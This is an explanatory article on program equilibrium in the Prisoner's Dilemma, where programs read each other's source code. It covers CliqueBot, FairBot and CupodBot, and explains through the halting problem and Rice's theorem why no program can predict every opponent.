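# Computational limits on predicting an opponent's program

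## Programs that play games by reading each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the complete source code of the other player's program and then chooses a move. If a program could predict its opponent's move from that code, it could cooperate with programs that will cooperate in return and guard against the rest. How far this is possible depends more on the limits of computation than on the players' interests. Computability theory deals with what programs can find out at all. Proof theory and complexity theory deal with how long a proof or calculation has to be, and cryptography deals with ways to write a program that runs normally but reveals very little to readers of its code.

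In the 1980s, economists and computer scientists began to study games played by programs that read each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the subject open-source game theory and include institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. For decades the programs were short examples that researchers wrote by hand, but language models now write them too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, set up repeated contests in which AI agents wrote programs, read the code their opponents had submitted in the previous round, and then rewrote their own.

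### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz illustrates it with two programmers who must each choose whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Both are better off if both allow it than if both refuse. But each does best by refusing while the other allows it, and worst by allowing it while the other refuses. Game theorists call allowing access "cooperating" (C) and refusing it "defecting" (D). The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

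| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is one unit better in either case, so it "strictly dominates" cooperating. The same holds for the second player, so two players who follow this reasoning end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about how the other one thinks.

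Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice.

The dominance argument assumes that the other player's move stays the same whether a player chooses C or D. This assumption is easy to miss because it is obviously true in the ordinary game, where two people choose separately and neither sees the other's choice. It can fail when programs read each other, because they can then affect each other's moves.

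### Submitting a program instead of a move

In the program game version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player writes a program that takes a text as input and outputs C or D. A referee runs each program on the other's source code, then assigns payoffs according to the table. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the "base game" here, meaning the ordinary game whose moves the programs output. Each program receives the other's code but not the other's move, so the base game is still simultaneous.

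Each player chooses a program to submit. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would earn more by submitting a different one if the other player's program stayed the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz introduced the term, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) still defines it in essentially this way.

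The usual way to study what programs can find out about each other is to treat each program as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an endless tape of cells with a symbol in each, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, an internal state, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and that rule gives the next action and the next state. Alan Turing argued that such a machine can carry out any step-by-step method, and computer scientists generally accept this. So if no Turing machine can perform some task, no program in Python or any other language can perform it either.

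The table of rules is a finite piece of text, so one machine can take another machine's rules as input. This makes program games possible. However, a machine that fits the definition may never stop.

### Three simple programs

The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C, and DefectBot always outputs D. A third program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. In Python-like code, with `source` standing for the full text of a program, they look like this:

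```
def CooperateBot(opponent_source):
    return "C"

def DefectBot(opponent_source):
    return "D"

def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot.source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CliqueBot has to compare its input with its own text, but a program cannot store a complete copy of itself in quotation marks, because it would have to be longer than itself. It can instead store a copy of only its instructions and use that copy twice. Howard's plain-English version consists of a few sentences of instructions followed by the same sentences in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words and that the rest of it is those same words in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the whole algorithm passes. Howard's appendix gives a working BASIC version of 37 lines, half of which are a stored copy of the other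 half.

Programmers call this trick quining, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The general result behind it is the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It implies that any program can include the step "obtain your own source code". MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the theorem explains that any machine with such a step can be converted into an ordinary Turing machine without one. Self-reference is therefore convenient but adds no computing power.

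When the three programs meet, they earn the following payoffs (the row program's payoff comes first):

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, X, the opposing CliqueBot defects because X's text differs from its own. X then earns 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, no matter how sophisticated it is or how much computing power it has. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also never earns 0, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which also cooperates. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call a program with this property unexploitable.

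So mutual cooperation, which no equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot game allows, becomes an equilibrium when the players submit programs. The dominance argument no longer applies, because a player who replaces CliqueBot with DefectBot also changes the opponent's move. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, so cooperation is not guaranteed. Each earns 1, and no other program could earn more against a DefectBot, because it always defects.

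### What one comment does

CliqueBot has an obvious weakness. Suppose that two players both intend to submit it, and one of them adds a comment, a line of explanation for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    # cooperate only with an exact copy
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot.source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Each program now receives a text that differs from its own by one line. Both comparisons fail, both programs defect, and the players earn 1 each. The new pair is not even an equilibrium, since either player could go from 1 to 2 by submitting an exact copy of the other's version. (If both players make that correction at the same time, they merely exchange versions and still earn 1 each.)

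Howard noticed the problem, using extra spaces instead of the comment in the example above. Howard describes the resulting population as having many types that differ only minutely, yet cooperate only with their own type. LaVictoire and colleagues compare an ecology of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques."

There are ways to loosen the requirement that the two programs match exactly. A program could strip out comments and spaces before comparing, but a different variable name would still make the comparison fail. It could include a list of acceptable opponents, but its author would have to foresee every program worth cooperating with and leave out any that would not cooperate back. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two otherwise very different programs could recognise each other. The two subroutines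 must still match exactly, so the players must have agreed on the subroutine's text beforehand.

All of these repairs compare the programs' texts, but the opponent's text affects a player's payoff only by determining the opponent's move. If the opponent is going to output C, cooperating earns 2 whether or not the two programs have a single line in common. A better program would therefore predict the opponent's behaviour instead of comparing texts. One well-known attempt is FairBot_k, which cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it.

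Language models can often predict what a program will do from its source code even after cosmetic changes, at least in easy cases. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the original programs. It scored 88.0% when comments were removed and class names were replaced with meaningless labels, and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled. Any one of those edits would have made a CliqueBot switch from cooperating to defecting. But even with the original programs, the model was wrong about roughly one in eight, against the simplest possible opponent.

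### Where the setting came from

At least three people invented CliqueBot independently. The economist Preston McAfee described it in terms of recursion theory in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard learned of McAfee's paper only when the 1988 article was about to go to print, and added a note saying so.

Howard was trying to make sense of an argument for cooperating that Anatol Rapoport had put forward in 1966. It holds that if both players are perfectly rational and in the same situation, they will reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. It is hard to say whether this is sound for people, because it is unclear what being "perfectly rational" commits them to. Howard replaced the people with programs, taking up a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore that players might read each other's code before a game. Two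 players are then the same kind of reasoner exactly when they are the same program. In an imaginary tournament, Howard entered five copies of a self-recognising program, there named MIRROR, and five copies of a program that always defects, and let every copy play every other once. Each defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR earns 2 against each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Binmore continued to regard cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

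Tennenholtz's 2004 paper gave the subject its central definition and a much more general theorem. Programs that use the same method of comparing texts and punishing any mismatch can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs the players could reach in the base game by choosing their moves, at random if necessary, as long as each player receives at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1.

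The programs in Tennenholtz's proofs are written in a deliberately small language. It has assignments, if-then-else statements and tests for equality, but no loops, so every program stops, and it always produces a move if each of its branches ends in one. These restrictions also mean that a program can get almost no information about its opponent, because it can test whether two program texts are the same but cannot run or analyse the other program. For richer languages, Tennenholtz notes in a footnote, one would require every program to reach a move whatever the other players submit. Duclaux and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition by admitting only sets of programs in which each one halts against every other.

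In a language with loops, it can be very hard to check that a program will always output a move. The most natural way for a program to predict its opponent is to simulate the opponent's response to its own source code, wait for the result, and then choose a move. This works against CooperateBot or DefectBot. But as Howard pointed out, when two programs of this design meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever outputs a move. No general method can detect all such cases in advance, because no program can tell correctly, for every program and input, whether the computation will stop (the halting problem). A program that does more than match texts must therefore either limit its own search or face only certain kinds of opponents.

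## Why no program can predict every opponent

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved closely related results in a paper published in 1936–37, and the logician Martin Davis seems to have named the problem in lectures in 1952. The proof that no program can solve it is short, and the main argument about predicting opponents uses the same trick.

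### The halting problem

Suppose that somebody has written `halts(program, input)`, which always returns True or False and is always right. Anyone could then use it inside the following program:

```
def Reverse(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True: pass    # run forever
    return "done"
```

`Reverse` takes the text of a program, uses `halts` to find out whether that program would stop on its own text, and then does the opposite. A program can run on its own text, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. The next step is to run `Reverse` on its own text.

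- If `halts` returns True, `Reverse` runs forever, so the right answer was False.
- If `halts` returns False, `Reverse` returns "done" and stops, so the right answer was True.

Either way `halts` is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. The argument does not depend on how `halts` works, so a better design or a faster computer would not help.

### Rice's theorem

In a program game, players mostly care about which move the opponent outputs, not only whether it halts. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost every question about what programs do.

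Rice's theorem is that for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output (if any) a program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

"Cooperates against CliqueBot" is a non-trivial semantic property, since CooperateBot has it and DefectBot does not. CliqueBot can easily check the property "has exactly the same text as CliqueBot" because it is not semantic. A program with a different text could make all the same moves.

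The proof turns any program that decides such a property into one that solves the halting problem. Let Loop be a program that never stops on any input, and suppose that Loop lacks the property. Some other program, Q, must have it. Given any machine M and input w, write a new program T that does two things:

1. Run M on w and throw away the result.
2. Run Q on T's own input and return whatever Q returns.

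If M halts on w, T always reaches step 2 and computes what Q computes, so T has the property. If M does not halt on w, T never gets past step 1, so it behaves like Loop and lacks the property. A program that could decide whether T has the property could therefore decide whether M halts on w. It would always finish, because it would work from T's text without having to run T. But no program can solve the halting problem, so no program can decide the property.

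Loop does have some properties, such as "does not cooperate against CliqueBot", because it never outputs a move. For these properties, the same proof works on the opposite property, here "cooperates against CliqueBot", which Loop lacks. A program that decided one of them could decide the other by swapping its answers.

### An opponent that may never move

To turn this proof into a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent, use CooperateBot as Q. For any machine M, with its input already on its tape, a player can submit this program:

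```
def DelayedCooperator(opponent_source):
    run(M)
    return "C"
```

The program cooperates with everyone if M halts and never outputs a move otherwise. A predictor that could correctly predict whether any given opponent of this kind will cooperate would solve the halting problem.

In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich use the same construction to study collusion. They had entered teams of programs in tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Most members of a team let its leader defect against them to raise the leader's score. Slany and Kienreich considered whether an organiser with everyone's source code could always detect this. In their simplified definition, two programs collude if, after a given number of moves, one defects a given number of times in a row while the other cooperates. Their proof pairs a program that always cooperates with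 one that first runs M, then cooperates for a while, then defects. The pattern appears only if M halts, so no program can detect it in every case.

This result holds only because a program might never produce its moves. If all the programs are certain to finish, the organiser can run each pair and look for the pattern. Even then, the pattern does not show what the programmers intended. In one league, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring entries of feeding points to the winner, until they saw that the same entries also fed points to Slany and Kienreich's own program without any arrangement.

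Game designers can discourage programs that never move by penalising the players who submit them, but the penalties do not help anyone recognise such a program. Tennenholtz assumes a very low payoff for a player whose program is faulty. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any Turing machine but gives a payoff of zero to a player whose program never outputs a move. If the opponent's program does output one, the opponent gets the best payoff possible for that move, minus a deduction for running time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, that is 3 for defecting or 2 for cooperating, before the deduction.

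### The contrarian program

Even if a designer admitted only programs that always halt, not every opponent would be predictable, as a more direct argument shows.

Let A be any program that halts on every input, and suppose its author wants it to cooperate with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. The contrarian program, B, runs A on B and then does the opposite:

```
def B(opponent_source):
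    if A(B.source) == "C":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

B contains a full copy of A, and it can obtain its own source code by quining. There are only two possibilities when A and B meet:

| A's move against B | B's move | Move A should have made | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | D | 0, 3 |
| D | C | C | 3, 0 |

A makes the wrong move in both rows because it is supposed to match B's move, while B is built to differ from A's. So no program that always halts can do what A's author wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same example without programs. If Row adopts the strategy "do the same as Column" and Column adopts "do the opposite of Row", none of the game's four outcomes satisfies both strategies.

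B always halts, because it runs A once, A halts on every input, and B then makes a single comparison. A rule that admits only programs that always halt would therefore admit B. B would not always halt if it ran whatever opponent it met instead of its stored copy of A, because two such programs would run each other forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pairs like this as "incoherent".

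B also ignores its input, so it makes the same move against everyone. For example, if A is CliqueBot, A defects against B because their texts differ, so B always cooperates, exactly as CooperateBot does. A can therefore be wrong even about an opponent whose behaviour is as simple as possible, because that behaviour can be hard to work out from the code.

The contrarian program may not be a good one to submit. B earns 3 if A cooperates with it but 0 if A defects, whereas DefectBot never earns less than 1. This matters for the dispute over whether such programs would appear in practice, but the proof only requires that B exist.

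The argument also applies to programs that predict without playing. Let P be a program that always halts and predicts the move of any program against any other. A contrarian program can run P on itself and do the opposite of the prediction. *Decision Theories*, a series of posts about an imaginary tournament between programs, describes this as the classic way to make a predictor fail, by running it on a modified version of itself so that any correct answer leads to a contradiction. The posts recommend predictors that may also answer "Unknown". Such a predictor can avoid all errors, but only by leaving some questions unanswered, a trade-off that one-sided tests also make.

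### Predicting while playing

An observer can find out what B will do by running it and waiting, as with any program that always halts. This does not contradict the proof, because A cannot use the same method without breaking the rule that all programs must halt on every input. If A simulated B, B would run A on B, A would simulate B again, and neither would ever output a move.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote that a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot do so while taking part in the game. In the framework of Duclaux and colleagues, for example, a referee could run every pair of programs and write all the results in a table, because the set is finite and every pairing halts. But if the set contains both A and its contrarian program,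 A still makes the wrong move against that program.

More powerful machines have the same problem. A "halting oracle" is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. A program with access to this device could predict every ordinary program. But as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, it could not in general predict another program with the same access, since that program could also do the opposite of whatever was predicted.

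### No general method, but many solvable cases

These theorems show that every program A that always halts is wrong about some opponent. That opponent may depend on A, so the theorems do not show that every program is wrong about the same opponent.

A's author can fix the mistake about B by adding a line that recognises B's text and returns the right move. The new program will still be wrong about its own contrarian, which runs the new program instead of A, and the author can fix that mistake the same way. Each contrarian program is predictable, but repeating these repairs never produces a program that predicts every opponent correctly.

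For any single pairing, a very simple program can predict correctly. If one program always outputs "it will cooperate" and another always outputs "it will not", one of them is right, although it may be hard to tell which. "Undecidable", as computer scientists use the word for problems like halting, therefore applies only to infinite collections of questions.

Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" when a particular proof system can neither prove nor disprove it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that such cases are easy to create. Their players are formulas of arithmetic, and a player cooperates if its formula is true. They use a series of proof systems that starts with Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers), and each later system adds the assumption that the one before it is free of contradictions.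 One player they mention has a move that depends on the consistency of a system stronger than all of these, so none of them can prove whether it cooperates, though a stronger system might. If an ordinary program halts against a given opponent, its move can be proved, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof.

Large classes of programs are also completely predictable. Barasz and colleagues call CooperateBot and DefectBot "clearly decidable". CooperateBot's only instruction is to return C, so any player can be certain of earning 3 by defecting against it. A program that recognises code of this form is easy to write, but it would not recognise every program that behaves the same way, such as the contrarian program for CliqueBot. Rice's theorem rules out any program that would.

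Loop-free programs can be more complicated. The following one defects against two programs that would defect against it and cooperates with everyone else:

```
def ListBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == DefectBot.source:
        return "D"
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot.source:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Suppose ListBot's opponent is a program X whose text matches neither of the two on the list. Both comparisons fail, so ListBot reaches the last line and cooperates. X can predict this by running the same two comparisons on its own text. The method works for any loop-free program built from such comparisons, because each line runs at most once. ListBot cannot simulate X in return because it has no loops, and this restriction makes it easy to predict.

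Another way to avoid the contradiction is to restrict whose strategy can depend on whose. Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the 1988 article) did this with a hierarchy of games, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. One player, Column, chooses among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy Row's move, or do the opposite of Row's move. Row then chooses a strategy that assigns C or D to each of Column's four rules, which gives 16 possible strategies. Each combination produces exactly one outcome, so there is nothing to simulate. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when Column copies and Row cooperates only if Column copies. If Column switches to any other rule, Row defects and Column earns at most 1 instead of 2. If Row switches to a strategy that defects against copying, both earn 1. However, the hierarchy does not explain how the players would decide which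 of them responds to the other.

A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory is predictable in principle, because it has only finitely many configurations and must therefore either halt or return to an earlier one and repeat itself forever. But a machine with a million two-state parts has at least 2^1,000,000 configurations, far too many for anyone to wait through.

### Confirming cooperation by running a program

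Without restrictions like these, an observer can still run its opponent's source code and wait. If the program is going to output C (cooperate) or D (defect), it will do so after a finite number of steps, and the observer will then know its move for certain. But if the program is still running after a million steps, it may output C on the next step or never.

Computer scientists call a question like "will this program cooperate?" semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure always confirms a "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". An observer could list every pairing in which the first program cooperates with the second by alternating between pairings, so that one endless run does not hold up the rest. The observer runs the first pairing for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every pairing that leads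 to cooperation eventually appears on the list, but a pairing's absence so far does not show that it will never appear.

Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it halts, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never will. If there were one, an observer could alternate between its steps and the program's. Eventually either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never will, and this would solve the halting problem.

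For the same reason, no program can calculate a safe time to stop waiting. Suppose one could take any program and input and calculate a number of steps within which the program would halt, if it was going to halt. An observer could run the program for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. This, too, would solve the halting problem. A player can still set a time limit, but no program can calculate a long enough limit for every opponent.

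## Tests for whether an opponent will cooperate, and which errors they make

A player can't wait forever for certainty, so its program needs a test that reads the opponent's code, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the opponent. Suppose the player cooperates with every opponent the test accepts and defects against the rest. A test is sound if it accepts only opponents that cooperate, and complete if it accepts every opponent that cooperates.

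It is easy to make a test either sound or complete. Rejecting everyone is sound but turns the player into DefectBot, while accepting everyone is complete but turns the player into CooperateBot. No test can be both sound and complete, because the player would then match every opponent's move, which is impossible against the contrarian program, so designers have to choose which errors their tests will make.

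### What each error costs

Suppose that there are two kinds of opponent. A defector defects whatever the player does, and a willing cooperator cooperates if the player accepts it but defects if not. The player then earns the following:

| | Willing cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept (play C)** | 2 | 0 |
| **Reject (play D)** | 1 | 1 |

Each error lowers the payoff by one unit. If the opponent is a willing cooperator with probability p, accepting yields 2p on average and rejecting yields 1, so accepting is better when p is above 1/2. This threshold depends on the payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues use a version of the game in which mutual defection yields 0 and cooperating with a defector yields −1. Rejecting a willing cooperator then lowers the payoff by two units instead of one, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

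The calculation assumes that a willing cooperator's move depends on whether the player accepts it. CooperateBot, an unconditional cooperator, cooperates either way, so a player earns 3 by rejecting it and only 2 by accepting it, however confident the player is. Suppose the opponent is a willing cooperator with probability q, an unconditional cooperator with probability r and a defector with probability s. Accepting earns 2q + 2r and rejecting earns q + 3r + s. The difference is q − r − s, so unconditional cooperators count against accepting as much as defectors do, and accepting is better only if q is above 1/2.

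Defecting against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, may sound callous, but almost everyone would agree with it in an example from Barasz and colleagues. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and spread it. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

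The averages above also assume a fixed mix of opponents. If an opponent's designer can choose a program to suit the test, an unsound test is riskier than the averages suggest. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other and earn 2 each. If one of them would also cooperate with some program that defects against it, the other player can switch to that program and earn 3. If neither would, neither player can earn more than 2 by switching. So two programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium exactly when both are unexploitable. This is a strong reason to start with a sound test and then try to make it accept more opponents.

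### Recognising relatives

CliqueBot's test is sound, but it accepts only identical text.

*Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (Nakayama, 2000) widens the test to cover an infinite family of programs. The designer picks some instructions that do nothing, and counts two programs as kin if they are identical apart from any number of these instructions at the end. A program can check for kinship by removing this padding from its own text and its opponent's, then comparing what remains.

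By the recursion theorem, there is a program that cooperates with padded copies of itself and defects against every other program. Padding doesn't change what a program does, so the copies cooperate in return and the test is sound. But the test doesn't recognise a copy with a comment in the middle or a renamed variable.

Designers might want to accept every program that behaves the same way as their own, but Rice's theorem rules out a test that recognises them all. Programs that the test misses can do badly. Let K be a program that recognises its kin, and let Z be a complete rewrite of K that makes the same move as K against every opponent but that K doesn't recognise as kin. K cooperates with its own copy, so Z cooperates with K. K defects against Z and earns 3, while Z earns 0. Nakayama calls programs like Z self-sacrificing, since Z cooperates with K's family but defects against an exact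 copy of itself.

The programs K and Z make the same moves against every opponent, but only Z can be exploited. Both cooperate with the members of K's family, which cooperate with K but not with Z. Whether a test is sound therefore depends on which program uses it.

Nakayama also considers a program that would cooperate with every kinship-recognising program, whatever its family, and defect against all others. Rice's theorem again shows that no program can do this. The problem is harder than the halting problem, because no procedure can reliably confirm that a program recognises its kin, or that it doesn't. Intuitively, one would have to check its moves against infinitely many opponents.

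### Restricting the language

Another way to widen a test is to restrict what opponents can be. *Program Equilibrium: A Program Reasoning Approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) replaces general programs with small decision trees. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each tree has the form "cooperate if this condition holds, otherwise defect", and the condition can refer to either player's move. The idea comes from model checking, a standard way to verify that a system with finitely many states has some property.

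Nobody runs these strategies one step at a time. Instead, one looks for stable outcomes, which are combinations of moves that agree with every player's rule. Different pairs of rules have different numbers of stable outcomes:

| First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | Stable outcomes (first player's move, then second's) |
|---|---|---|
| always | if the first player does | (C, C) |
| if the second player does | if the first player does | (C, C) and (D, D) |
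| if the second player does | if the first player doesn't | none |
| if the first player does | if the second player does | all four |

In the last row, each player's rule is "I cooperate if I cooperate", which any move satisfies.

Rewording a rule doesn't change the stable outcomes here. They stay the same if one player writes "cooperate if it is not the case that the other player doesn't cooperate", whereas CliqueBot would have rejected the new text. A player who cooperates exactly when the other does also never earns 0 in a stable outcome and never defects against a cooperator. This test is both sound and complete, but only when a stable outcome exists. None exists for the rule in the third row, which is the counterpart of the contrarian program.

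Barasz and colleagues object that the approach is not an algorithm, because many interesting pairs have several stable outcomes or none. In the second row, for example, both (C, C) and (D, D) fit the rules, and the players have no rule for choosing between them.

Finding stable outcomes can also be hard. With two players and one round, there are only four combinations of moves to check, but the number doubles with each extra player. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stable outcome exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody knows one. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each true-or-false variable becomes a player who may make either move, and one more player has a rule that allows a stable outcome only if the moves make the formula true.

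### Searching for a proof

FairBot_k can face any program, because its test is a search for a proof. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def FairBot_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, opponent_source,
                    "opponent cooperates with FairBot_k"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The function `proof_search` checks whether each text of at most k symbols is a valid proof of the claim in a fixed proof system, such as Peano arithmetic. There are only finitely many such texts, so the search always ends.

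FairBot_k is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. FairBot_k cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and a sound system cannot prove this about a defector. This holds for every k and every opponent, including one that never outputs a move, since the claim that such a program cooperates is also false. If the axioms contradicted each other, the system could prove anything, and with a large enough k FairBot_k would cooperate with DefectBot.

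When k is large enough, FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot and even with other FairBots, although each FairBot must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this a proof of concept, because programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people can't. The exact wording of an opponent's program affects FairBot much less than it affects CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues show that, with no limit on proof length, FairBot treats two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic can prove that they always make the same moves.

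FairBot_k searches only for proofs of at most k symbols, so it defects against any cooperator whose cooperation has no proof that short. If k is 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits in 10 symbols. Critch and colleagues point out that even with a larger k, it defects against cooperators whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled to analyse. Programmers therefore have a reason to make their programs' cooperation easy to verify.

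### Accepting one more program

If a sound test is for a fixed property, such as "cooperates with CliqueBot", its designer can always improve it by adding programs that it misses. By Rice's theorem, any sound test for this property that always halts must miss some program, X, that has it. The designer can add a line that accepts X's exact text. The new test still halts and is still sound, and it accepts one more program. It must also miss another one, so there is no best sound test for the property, and the designer can keep improving the test indefinitely.

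The property that matters to a player is "cooperates with me", and this changes whenever the player's program does. Suppose that a program called Fan cooperates only with CliqueBot's exact text. CliqueBot rejects Fan, so its designer adds a line to accept it:

```
def CliqueBot2(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == Fan.source:
        return "C"
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot2.source:
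        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Fan and the old CliqueBots defect against CliqueBot2 because its text differs from CliqueBot's. CliqueBot2 cooperates with Fan and so earns 0 against it, whereas the original CliqueBot earned 3. Barasz and colleagues note that a player can safely add only programs that would cooperate with the changed version. CooperateBot always meets this condition, but adding it lowers the player's payoff against CooperateBot from 3 to 2.

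A designer could avoid the problem by testing for a fixed property instead, but the player could then be exploited. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text passes this test and defects against JustBot.

No program does best against every opponent. For any program A, someone could write an opponent that defects against A and cooperates with every other program. A earns at most 1 against it, while DefectBot (or CooperateBot, if A is DefectBot) earns at least 2. Barasz and colleagues make the more general point that an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code.

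### Cooperating by default

CupodBot_k has the opposite default from FairBot_k. Its name, which also comes from Critch and colleagues, stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
def CupodBot_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, opponent_source,
                    "opponent defects against CupodBot_k"):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

If the proof system is sound, CupodBot_k defects only against opponents that really defect, so its test is complete and it never exploits anyone. But others can exploit it, as Critch and colleagues illustrate with DefectBot. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot_k can't find a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a limit of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it finds one and both players earn 1. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write out that proof by hand. CupodBot_k would still cooperate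 with a defector whose code is hard enough to analyse.

### What happens when the two defaults meet

In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k, FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k and CupodBot_k cooperates, but they could not prove it. Swapping C and D throughout one program gives the other, so by symmetry the two should make opposite moves. But the proof system might not treat C and D alike, in which case a proof about defection might fit within k symbols when the corresponding proof about cooperation did not.

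In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system that they designed to be symmetric, and they proved the result for every k. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They included this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts the same. The argument then goes as follows:

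1. **Swap the moves in a proof.** Take any proof and replace every C with D and every D with C. The logical steps are still valid, because the rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears. The axioms of arithmetic don't mention the moves, and the new axiom turns into its other version, which is also an axiom. The result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length. So a statement has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the swapped statement does.
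2. **Swap the moves in the programs.** FairBot_k becomes CupodBot_k, and CupodBot_k becomes FairBot_k. The swap has to reach the programs named inside a statement too, but arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, which contains no C or D to swap. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name built from the two move symbols where necessary, so that swapping the symbols also swaps the program.
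3. **Compare the two searches.** FairBot_k looks for a proof that "CupodBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". Swapping the moves turns this into "FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k", which is exactly what CupodBot_k tries to prove. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. **Work out the moves.** If both searches succeed, FairBot_k cooperates and CupodBot_k defects. If both fail, FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates.
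5. **Rule out one case.** FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so the searches can't both succeed. Both fail, and FairBot_k earns 3 while CupodBot_k earns 0.

Here FairBot_k wrongly rejects a cooperator, and CupodBot_k wrongly accepts a defector. Raising both budgets equally doesn't help, because the same argument applies at the new k. The argument doesn't cover programs with different budgets, since the statements in step 3 would no longer match. Duclaux and colleagues also verified the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

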